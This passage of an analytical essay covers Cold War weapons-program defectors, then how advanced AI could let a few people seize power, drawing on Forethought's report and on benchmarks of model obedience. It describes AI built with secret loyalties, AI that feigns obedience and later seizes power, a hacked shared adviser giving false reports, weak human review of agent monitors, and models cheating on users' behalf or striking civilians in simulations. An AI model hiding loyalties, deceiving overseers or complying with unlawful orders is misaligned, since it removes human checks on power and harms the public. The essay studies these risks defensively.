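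In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons. It then greatly expanded its own program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments had suspicions but little proof.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Leningrad institute run by Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program. As its director, he understood what the work was for, unlike most of the staff. In October 1989, on a business trip to Paris, he asked the British for asylum. He told British intelligence that the program was several times larger than the West had thought and that it had developed antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. He gave up his country and his institute, though he later found research work in Britain.

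The British and American governments kept his information from the public and raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where staff who had cleaned up the evidence denied everything. Kanatzhan Alibekov, the agency's first deputy director, later admitted in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), published under the name Ken Alibek, that he had helped organize the deception.

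Alibek had led the development of a potent anthrax weapon, and he knew more about the Soviet program than almost anyone outside the army. His superiors had told him that the Americans also had a secret program. In December 1991 he visited the American sites on the Soviets' list with a Soviet delegation and found disused buildings and ordinary medical research. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969. Alibek resigned soon after he returned, and in 1992 he secretly moved to the United States with his family.

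By then President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted that the program existed and had banned it by decree in April 1992. Alibek cannot have caused either step, although his detailed account helped American officials judge what Yeltsin had left out. Pasechnik has a stronger claim to have influenced Yeltsin's decisions, because his defection led directly to the first visits and made the program harder to deny. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed, and Yeltsin wanted Western aid and had little money for secret laboratories. Pasechnik's information might have had much less effect on a government that felt secure.

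Policy changed only partly. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to nonmilitary biological sites. The visits dwindled and stopped within a few years amid disputes over access, and foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories. Specialists doubt some of Alibek's more dramatic claims, such as one about combining smallpox with Ebola. Outsiders who depend on one or two defectors from a compartmentalized program have few ways to check what they hear.

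### Vil Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that designed Soviet chemical weapons, went to the newspapers. He headed a department that made sure foreign spies could not detect the institute's work from traces in the air and water. Because he had to know what those traces were, he knew that the institute was developing a new family of nerve agents, later called Novichok, while Soviet leaders were telling the world that they had stopped making chemical weapons.

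In October 1991 he published an article about this in a Moscow newspaper. It attracted little notice, but the institute dismissed him a few months later. In September 1992 he published a second article in *Moscow News* with another chemist, Lev Fedorov, just after negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The security service arrested him and held him for 11 days, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. He refused to cooperate with a closed trial in early 1994 and went back to jail for some weeks. Scientists and officials abroad protested. His defense argued that the secrecy rules he had supposedly broken were themselves secret, and that Russia's new constitution forbade punishing anyone under unpublished rules. Prosecutors dropped the case that March, and he later emigrated to the United States.

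Russia signed the convention in 1993, as it had intended to do regardless of Mirzayanov's disclosures. The treaty bans any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, so Novichok agents were illegal, but they were not on the lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor. Mirzayanov had withheld the formulas in 1992 but published them in his memoir *State Secrets* in 2008. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The following year the treaty's members added these agents to the lists. The attack did far more than the memoir to persuade them, but it helped that the world had known for 25 years what Novichok was and who had made it.

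### Leaving together

Dissent rarely stops a secret program, but it sometimes informs outsiders, as it did with Pasechnik and Mirzayanov. In the Manhattan Project, objections mostly reached outsiders only after the decision they concerned. Rotblat told nobody for about 40 years, and the petition stayed in a secret file until 13 years after the war. Dissenters who warned people in time had to leave the country or go to the press, and both are usually crimes.

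Perhaps these people failed to stop anything because they acted alone or too late. Experts on a new weapon are scarce, so a group resigning together could have slowed the work. At Los Alamos, the best time to do this was probably the second half of 1944. The laboratory had learned that summer that plutonium would not work in the gun-type bomb it had planned, and it needed a small number of specialists to develop a much harder design. If several dozen had left with Rotblat, the plutonium bomb might have come months later, and the war lasted only eight months after he sailed.

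A walkout in July 1945 would have achieved much less, because the design of the uranium bomb was complete by then and the Chicago scientists who signed the petition had little left to withhold. The people who could still have delayed Hiroshima that spring were the thousands of workers running the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, most of whom did not know what they were making. Gest scoffs at the official claim that hardly anyone understood the project, since he and his fellow chemists did, but he accepts that ordinary workers saw huge quantities of material going in and nothing coming out.

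Rotblat asked why more scientists with doubts did not quit once Germany was out of the race to build a bomb. Most often they told him they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no scruples and were content to let others decide. The physicist Richard Feynman said near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

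Secrecy kept the doubters from finding each other. Rotblat could not discuss his reasons, and by July 1945 the authorities had banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. In Singh's account of coups, a refusal spreads when others hear of it and expect more people to refuse. A chemist who considered resigning in 1945 did not know how many colleagues felt the same, and could assume that the army would replace him. Some could not resign, including at least two of the Chicago signers, who were soldiers in the army's technical detachment.

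Rivalry with an enemy was probably the strongest reason to stay, even when the enemy was no longer competing. Rotblat worked to counter a German bomb project that had already stalled, and Alibek to counter an American program that had ended before his career began. Their superiors controlled the information, and both men decided to leave when they learned the truth. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, suggests in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit news of the German failure so that the scientists would keep working.

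If the enemy is real, scientists will find it much harder to justify leaving a program together. A walkout from a democracy's program could give the lead to a dictatorship whose scientists cannot walk out, and those who stay may be the ones with the fewest scruples. Marnham recalls in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born and Lise Meitner, two of the leading physicists of the time, refused from the start to have anything to do with the bomb. Other able physicists did the work. It would be even harder to slow a program this way if AI could do the research, because its leaders would need fewer of the scarce people who might leave.

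## How many people a seizure of power needs when AI does most of the work

President Yoon's martial law failed partly because some of the soldiers and police he relied on held back. If most of them had been machines that obeyed him, far fewer people could have held back. In 2025 Forethought, an organization that researches the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

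They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. They acknowledge that nobody had built such AI by April 2025, but write that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Soldiers who could refuse, staff who could talk

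AI with singular loyalty obeys one person or a small group, even when this breaks the law or the institution's rules. A leader who replaced soldiers with such systems would no longer need the soldiers' support, and he could buy the systems without planning to seize power. In one scenario from Forethought, an army buys combat robots in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, and the army may not learn which ones until the head of state gives them.

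The head of state can make a respectable argument for this arrangement because he is often the formal commander of the armed forces. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal. Once the operators are gone, nobody will make that judgment unless the machine does, and generals may not want a robot that can overrule them.

AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks a senior executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. At present, the executive would need a lot of technical help, and any of the engineers might report the plan. If AI did the engineering, the executive could have one generation of models build the loyalty into the next, and an army that later inspected the finished models might not find it. This is the most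 speculative part of the argument. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods will also improve.

The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to much stronger AI than everyone else has. Raising a private army has always taken many workers and a long time, so somebody would notice. A person with exclusive access to AI that could design weapons and run factories might need none of those workers. They could also get political and legal advice without confiding in an aide who might object.

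Singular loyalty mainly removes people who could refuse an order, while secret loyalty and exclusive access mainly remove people who could expose a plan. AI could have this effect without replacing a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other troops from intervening.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a plan needs *N* people. Each of them independently has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, and one person doing so is enough to stop it. The plan then survives with probability 0.99 to the power *N*, as the second column below shows.

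| Number needed | People, 1% each | Vetted people, 0.1% each | Copies of one model that always decide alike, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |

On these assumptions, a plan that needs 1,000 people will almost certainly fail, while one that needs ten will probably survive. Nobody has measured the 1%, so the exact odds matter less than how quickly they fall as the number of people grows.

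A plan's chance of surviving depends almost entirely on the expected number of objectors, which is the number of people it needs multiplied by each person's chance of objecting. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of objecting. Vetting them until each is ten times less likely to object helps the leader as much as replacing 900 of them with AI. Either way, the plan survives about 37% of the time. Plotters have always vetted their helpers, but vetting is slow, and sounding people out can give the plan away. Automation can be easier to disguise, because the leader can present it as a way to save money.

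He can also choose which jobs to automate. Suppose 900 of his 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of objecting, and the other 100 each have a 5% chance. The plan then has about a 0.2% chance of going ahead without an objection. If AI replaces those 100, the chance rises to 41%, even though 900 people remain. The share of jobs automated can therefore be a poor measure of how likely the remaining staff are to stop the plan.

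Large groups of people also offer less protection than the formula implies, because their members are not independent. Soldiers in the same unit share training, news and grievances. For example, the mood in the ranks might be equally likely to favor the leader or to be hostile. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of objecting in the first case and a 1.9% chance in the second, the average is still 1%, but the plan now survives about 18% of the time.

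The formula's least realistic assumption is that one objector is enough. One person may be able to expose a secret, but a commander can usually replace one person who refuses. If he can manage with 950 of his 1,000 people, ten refusals will not stop him. He fails only if refusals spread, as they may when soldiers watch one another to see who is likely to win. If every ten refusals prompt another five, the initial ten grow to about 20 and the operation goes ahead. If every ten prompt another 15, nearly 600 people end up refusing, even after accounting for the fact that some who hear the news have already refused.

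If the leader replaces half of that force with AI that never refuses, each refusal reaches only half as many people who might follow it, though those people are as willing to refuse as before. Every ten refusals then prompt only seven or eight more. The five people who refuse at the outset become about 20 before refusals stop spreading, and the operation goes ahead.

Some people's refusals also matter far more than others'. The officers who delayed Yoon's helicopters may have mattered more than several hundred soldiers. To measure how well refusal can check a leader, *N* should include only people who know enough to object and whom the leader cannot quickly replace. By that count, some organizations already had a small *N* before AI. Thousands of people had clearance for Stellar Wind, but only a few could read the legal opinion behind it. Automating everyone else's work would have removed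 many potential leakers but very few people with clear grounds to refuse.

### Copies of one model

An army that adds 1,000 soldiers adds 1,000 people who might refuse, even if they resemble one another, but adding 1,000 copies of a model may not make a refusal any more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model's training will lead it to refuse a certain order. If every copy receives the order in the same circumstances and they all decide alike, the plan has a 99% chance of surviving whether it uses one copy or 1,000.

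Some copies of an AI model may refuse an order while others comply, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and each copy may have different instructions. This variation offers limited protection, because someone who gets a refusal can give the task to another copy that knows nothing about it, whereas a person who refuses remembers the order and may warn others. Variation would help much more if a copy could report the request to someone outside, since a report from one copy in 1,000 might then be enough. Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent parties when anyone asks them for help with a coup.

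Using identical copies of a model can also work against a plotter. Among 1,000 soldiers he will probably find a few who are willing to shoot, but if a model reliably refuses, none of its copies will. This protection depends on how reliably the model refuses, which testers can try to measure, and on who can retrain it.

Militaries could also buy AI from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends. If an operation needs three different models and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the operation goes ahead 97% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it goes ahead 12.5% of the time, so using several models helps much only when each is fairly likely to refuse. It doesn't help at all if the commander can give the whole job to whichever model complies. Militaries would have to make sure that no single supplier's systems were enough for a coup, and Forethought adds that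 the suppliers must not all have built their systems with the same company's AI.

People who take advice from the same model also lose some of their independence. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to make it falsely report to them that a coup has broad support. The number of officers stays the same, but they all reason from one false report. If coups are coordination problems, as Singh argues, a belief in broad support is exactly what plotters need to spread.

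### How long people keep secrets

Research on conspiracies offers a rough check on the assumed 1%. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated how fast secrets leak, mainly to show that large hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would soon have been exposed. Grimes assumed that each of *N* people leaks independently with a small probability *p* per year, and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. He put the expected number of leaks per year at φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the probability of exposure within *t* years at 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

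Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. His estimates range from about four to about 245 leaks per million people per year. At the lowest rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years if it has no more than about 2,500 members, and for ten years if it has no more than about 1,250.

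All of these rates are far below 1%. Even at the highest, a plan shared by 1,000 people would have less than a 2% chance of leaking within a month, but about an 89% chance within ten years. Refusal is therefore probably a greater threat than leaks to a quick coup, while leaks are the greater threat to a slow, secret buildup of weapons. Grimes's rates are weak evidence of how often soldiers refuse, because few people in his cases faced a decision as immediate as whether to storm a parliament that night.

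Grimes's estimates are unreliable even for leaks. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as conspirators, though he knew far fewer would have heard of the program, and this lowers the estimated leak rate. He also used only secrets that were exposed, which raises it. His formula caps φ at one, so no group of any size reaches a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years. It also has the chance of exposure fall as conspirators die, although an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes acknowledges that he left out how conspirators influence one another, which may matter most in a coup.

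Journalists revealed part of Stellar Wind in December 2005, a little over four years after it began. If all 3,033 people on the later list had known of it from the start, the chance of exposure by then would have been about 5% at the lowest estimated rate and about 89% at the highest. Both figures are too high, because many of those people got access later. One case cannot settle the rate, but this one suggests that the lowest estimate is too low.

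### People a plotter would still need

The staff of an AI company are the people most likely to notice a secret loyalty, and at Anthropic the company's own model now does part of their work. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

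People still supervise all of the measured work, but they cannot look closely at much of it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked more than 20,000 of the agents' decisions in August, about one in 47,000. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that about 50 of them reached a person. Even if the monitors work well, an employee who reads those 50 transcripts sees what the software selected, and an executive who wanted to hide something might have authority over that software. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would be harder for such an executive to control.

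A company may use AI to do more research with the same people, so the 26% does not mean that Anthropic could dismiss 26% of its staff. However, The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If each employee had a 1% chance of exposing an executive's plan, the plan would stay secret 37% of the time in a company of 100 and practically never in a company of 10,000. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which creates commercial pressure to have people check less of what the AI writes.

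Outside the AI companies, people still make the chips, supply the electricity, and guard and repair the machines. Their power to stop a coup by refusing to work depends on how soon the refusal would take effect. Chipmakers could cripple an AI program over several years by withholding new chips, but existing chips would keep working through a coup that lasted one night. A power company could cut off a data center in minutes, although backup generators might run it for hours or days, and the engineers would have to know which data center the coup relied on. Mechanics who charge, arm and repair drones could probably ground a fleet within days. Guards might be the quickest, if they let in someone who could shut the system down.

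Forethought expects robots to take over physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task, so mechanics and guards may keep their power to refuse longer than programmers.

Lawyers matter only to a leader who wants to look legitimate. AI can draft a legal opinion that the president has the authority to dissolve the legislature, but judges, banks and foreign governments may want it signed by a person they can hold responsible.

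The people who hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model) have the most direct control over it. They can withdraw the model, or retrain it to refuse or to obey. There are few of them, and Forethought worries that the senior executives among them could plot to seize power. If the government runs its own copy on a classified network, the company's staff may be unable to switch that copy off.

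### People who only approve

Many people will keep their jobs but spend their time approving what a machine proposes, as already happens in American targeting. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that AI tools including Claude flagged potential targets for commanders in the war with Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts possible targets into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The new arrangement is surely more efficient, but the people who moved the detections each saw part of the process and could have asked a question.

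Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. A commander can therefore comply with the law on this point by approving a target that software found, checked and ranked.

In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, the legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro considers when a soldier in this position must refuse. He starts from an Australian statute whose test, much like the American one, is whether service members knew or could reasonably be expected to have known that an order was unlawful. He thinks the duty to disobey still applies with autonomous systems, but in a new form that requires soldiers to learn how a system reaches its recommendations and take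 reasonable steps to check them, for example against satellite images or reports from people on the ground.

Suppose a system labels schoolchildren in a yard as enemy fighters, and an officer orders a soldier to approve a strike on them. If the soldier's video feed shows children playing football, the order is manifestly unlawful despite the label. If he has only the label, nothing about the order looks wrong, and he probably has a defense. If he had the video but did not open it, a court would have to decide whether he could reasonably have been expected to look. His guilt depends on what the system shows him and how much time he has, and his superiors largely control both.

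Walker-Munro compares trust in such a system with our trust in an autopilot, which we need not understand because it is so reliable. But everyone finds out when an airliner crashes, whereas a soldier who approves the wrong target may never learn who was there, so he cannot easily judge from experience whether the system deserves his trust. Walker-Munro also warns that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. Even so, a good record would help the soldier in court by making his trust look reasonable.

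One concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 was that AI may leave people too little time to check its targeting. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), referred to worries about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' view that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes, and none represented the Defense Department, which might have disputed that view.

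The witnesses' worry is clear if ten officers work eight-hour shifts and a system proposes 100 targets a day, which gives them 48 minutes for each. If it proposes 1,000, they have less than five minutes, which is enough to read a summary but rarely enough to question someone on the ground. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgments people must make, and should use AI to improve oversight as well as speed. A second system could show the officer the evidence against striking each proposed target. This would help with honest mistakes, but it would help much less if an illegitimate commander chose both systems.

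The same arrangement could produce a list of politicians to arrest. The officers who approved the names would still count toward *N*, but they might have almost no chance of noticing anything wrong. If 100 approvers each had a 0.01% chance of objecting, the plan would go ahead 99% of the time, about as often as if it needed only one person, with a 1% chance of objecting.

### Unreliable AI, rivals and crowds

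A plotter might not be able to trust his AI. Forethought agrees that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects pressure on developers to make systems that follow the law, especially for military use. Most plotters would probably not risk a coup with AI that was obviously unreliable, but they could misjudge its loyalty. If the AI only pretended to obey, a plotter might go ahead, and Forethought suggests that his coup could succeed until the AI seized power for itself, which would leave the public no better off.

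Another objection is that a plotter's rivals, such as legislators, judges and opposition parties, will also have AI and could use it to detect the plot and organize against it. Forethought accepts that equal access would make a takeover hard, but expects access to narrow as training costs rise and leading companies use AI to speed up their own research. Those are forecasts, and competition could instead keep several companies close together. Equal access would protect well against a company head who relied on having better AI than everyone else. It would protect less against singular loyalty, because a president whose military drones obeyed every order could still defeat a parliament that had excellent AI lawyers.

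Armed forces are preparing to use more autonomous systems. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth told Congress about plans for a new autonomous warfare command. The plan does not show that machines will soon replace most soldiers, or that the machines will obey one person.

Ordinary people can also resist by striking or filling the streets. This objection is strong for now, because AI cannot drive most of a country's trucks, staff its hospitals or repair its power lines. If nearly everyone refused to work for a ruler, the economy would soon be ruined. Forethought replies that strikes might fail once AI could replace the strikers. Crowds may lose their power sooner than strikes do. In Seoul, the crowd could obstruct the soldiers largely because the soldiers were unwilling to hurt people, and machines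 without that reluctance could disperse a crowd of almost any size.

### Restoring a human check

Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could be set to act only after several officials approve. More tentatively, it suggests prohibiting autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Forethought also wants AI companies to tell employees, legislators from all major parties and outside auditors what their systems can do and who is using them. It wants the companies to train those systems to refuse illegal orders.

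A few people whose approval is required can be as strong a check as hundreds who are each unlikely to refuse. If five officials must all approve an operation, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, it goes ahead only about 3% of the time. If each person had only a 1% chance of refusing, about 345 people would have to approve the operation to provide the same protection. A country might therefore automate much of its army and still keep a strong human check, if these officials understood what they were approving and the leader could not dismiss them immediately. If he appointed all five for their loyalty, they would provide little protection. An army under attack may also have no time to collect five approvals, and a plotter would try to pass off his operation as that kind of emergency.

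If powerful AI is shared more widely, more people could misuse it. Forethought recommends sharing military capabilities only among several government bodies, and sharing most general-purpose capabilities with the public. It also advises governments not to merge the leading AI projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A merger might improve security and reduce racing between companies, but outsiders would find it much harder to check the merged project's systems for secret loyalties.

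Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it thinks some leaders would try to seize power only if it looked easy, so even removable safeguards could deter them. It also argues that a government cannot change its supplier's terms of service on its own. That is true contractually, but the government can pressure the supplier heavily or look for another with looser terms.

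## Tests of whether AI models refuse unlawful or dishonest instructions

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to refuse illegal orders. Researchers have measured how often models already refuse by giving them improper instructions and counting how many they carry out. Most of these tests involve only models, but one large project also gave the same instructions to people.

### Cheating on someone else's behalf

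In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used two standard tests of honesty. In the die-roll task, a participant sees ten rolls of a die and earns one cent for each point reported, so reporting ten sixes pays 60 cents whatever the die showed. The researchers had 390 people write short instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them, then asked what reports they had hoped to get. The answers showed which instructions were meant to produce only sixes. Another 975 people worked as agents, each following four instructions, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, followed them too. The agents did not know whether the writer had expected a person or a machine.

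The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for giving the reports that the writer of the instructions wanted, but they carried out only 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a further test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

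In the tax task, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Agents again acted on written instructions. When the writer of the instructions wanted to declare nothing, human agents obeyed in 26% of cases and machines in 61%. Both defied the instruction completely, declaring the full income, in 35% of cases. Human agents declared part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for machines.

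Colonel Cho Sung-hyun says he sent his men toward the National Assembly in Seoul but kept them at a bridge, which would be a similar compromise. Some of the human agents in the tax task may simply have misread the instructions or guessed that a partial declaration would look less suspicious. Even so, a ruler who replaced people with these AI models would have faced as much open refusal as before and much less partial obedience.

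The researchers also tested whether warnings would make the models more honest. They put each warning either in the system prompt, a company's standing instructions to the model that users normally don't see, or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, every warning made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the user's message ended with "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." Milder warnings in the user's message worked better in the tax task, except with Llama.

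A person who wants a model to cheat will not add a prohibition on cheating to the instructions. A company could add one automatically, but it would need to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate prohibition for it, which Köbis and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale. A government that ran its own copy of a model could also leave the prohibitions out.

The same project found that people cheat more when they do not have to spell out what they want. Among participants who reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% of those who set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" chose full accuracy. A minister could similarly tell an AI agent to make sure there are fewer protests by Friday, without ever giving a manifestly unlawful order. The agent would then have to recognize on its own that the most effective plan was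 illegal.

In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A commander who can compare several models before buying one may also choose a dishonest one, and then the average model's honesty would offer little protection.

These percentages do not predict how often soldiers or current models would refuse an illegal order. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models. By refusing, the human agents gave up at most 50 cents in the die-roll task and a dollar in the tax task, and they had no commander who could punish them. Cheating also did little harm. The same basic difference between people and machines appeared in both tasks, but the same team ran both with much the same models.

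### Milgram's volunteers

People obeyed much more often in the best-known experiments on obedience, which Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers to give another man a stronger electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the man was an actor who in most versions protested and demanded to be let out. In the version Milgram published first, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the highest setting, 450 volts.

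Milgram ran more than 20 versions of his experiment with very different results, so the often-quoted 65% is not a fixed fact about human nature. Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of the versions in 2014 and found that 44% of 740 volunteers had obeyed to the end. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth obeyed to the end. When two other supposed volunteers refused first, four of 40 continued, which fits Singh's view that soldiers watch one another. But when the volunteer performed a secondary task and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued.

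Researchers have since questioned what these results mean. A 2020 reanalysis of Milgram's records by Gina Perry and colleagues found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real obeyed less than those who had doubts. Other psychologists argue that many volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific purpose, not because they felt bound to obey. The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment up to the point where the man first demanded to be released, and stopped there for ethical reasons. He reported in 2009 that 70% of volunteers were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. The volunteers who heard the experimenter say they had no choice refused to continue.

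A model's obedience can't be compared with a single human rate, because how often people obey depends heavily on how a superior arranges the work. Milgram's volunteers obeyed most when they did a secondary job while someone else pressed the switch. An army that automates most of a task could put its remaining people in that position, and would leave fewer colleagues around them who might refuse first.

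### Requests to break the laws of war

In 2025 Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for help violating international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini refused more than 98%. Some refusals were curt, while others cited the relevant law. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited it most often, in 80% of cases.

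Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused nearly all of these requests related to war crimes, though both had carried out nearly every instruction to cheat at dice. They may have treated cheating at dice as trivial, as many people would. But developers also train models to refuse particular kinds of requests, and advice on attacking civilians is an obvious kind to include. A high refusal rate for war crimes is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request to falsify an election return.

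*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models propose lawful plans when given a military problem, whereas Mavi's prompts asked openly for something illegal. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and tested nine models in January and February 2026. Military law experts wrote checklists for judging the answers, and three language models applied them. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans met.

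| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Refusal rates and compliance scores have a correlation of about 0.7, largely because the three smallest models rarely refused and scored worst on compliance. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that refusals are "completely decoupled" from compliance. But refusals are a poor way to choose between good models. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and proposed more illegal actions when it answered.

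The models also refused inconsistently. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. The researchers attribute the difference to filters for politically sensitive subjects. If they are right, the models must have recognized the conflict without the names, so the scenarios were less anonymous than the researchers intended.

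Most violations happened because a model failed to recognize that a legal rule applied. The larger models mainly misjudged close questions, such as whether an attack would do disproportionate harm. The smallest ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Their scores fell further when the researchers compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely so that they could run on smaller computers. Llama 3.2-3B's score dropped from 31% to 7.5% at the strongest compression. An army that compressed a model to fit on a drone could therefore unintentionally make the model much less cautious about the law.

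The three language models that acted as judges were also among the nine tested, and they finished first, second and fourth. The experts' checklists limit how much the judges could favor their own answers, but scores from independent judges would have been more convincing.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested models in 90 simulated crises. In each, copies of a single model ran six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations, and strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets and five dual-use targets (places such as ports and power plants that serve both soldiers and civilians). Nobody ordered an attack on civilians, so the models were free to choose a lawful target or none.

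Meta's LLaMA 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its 30 simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Google's Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. These are small shares of the 252 actions that six countries can take in 14 turns, but the targets included refugee camps and hospitals. The models' strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the expected civilian deaths for each civilian or dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

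The list of options probably encouraged violence, because half of them were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges this and notes that no human officers played the same game, so we cannot tell whether they would have done better. The results are most useful for comparing models, and the difference between LLaMA and Gemini is too large to be due to chance.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. One question is about the limits on an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Of the 20 models with listed scores, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest,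 at 81.1%.

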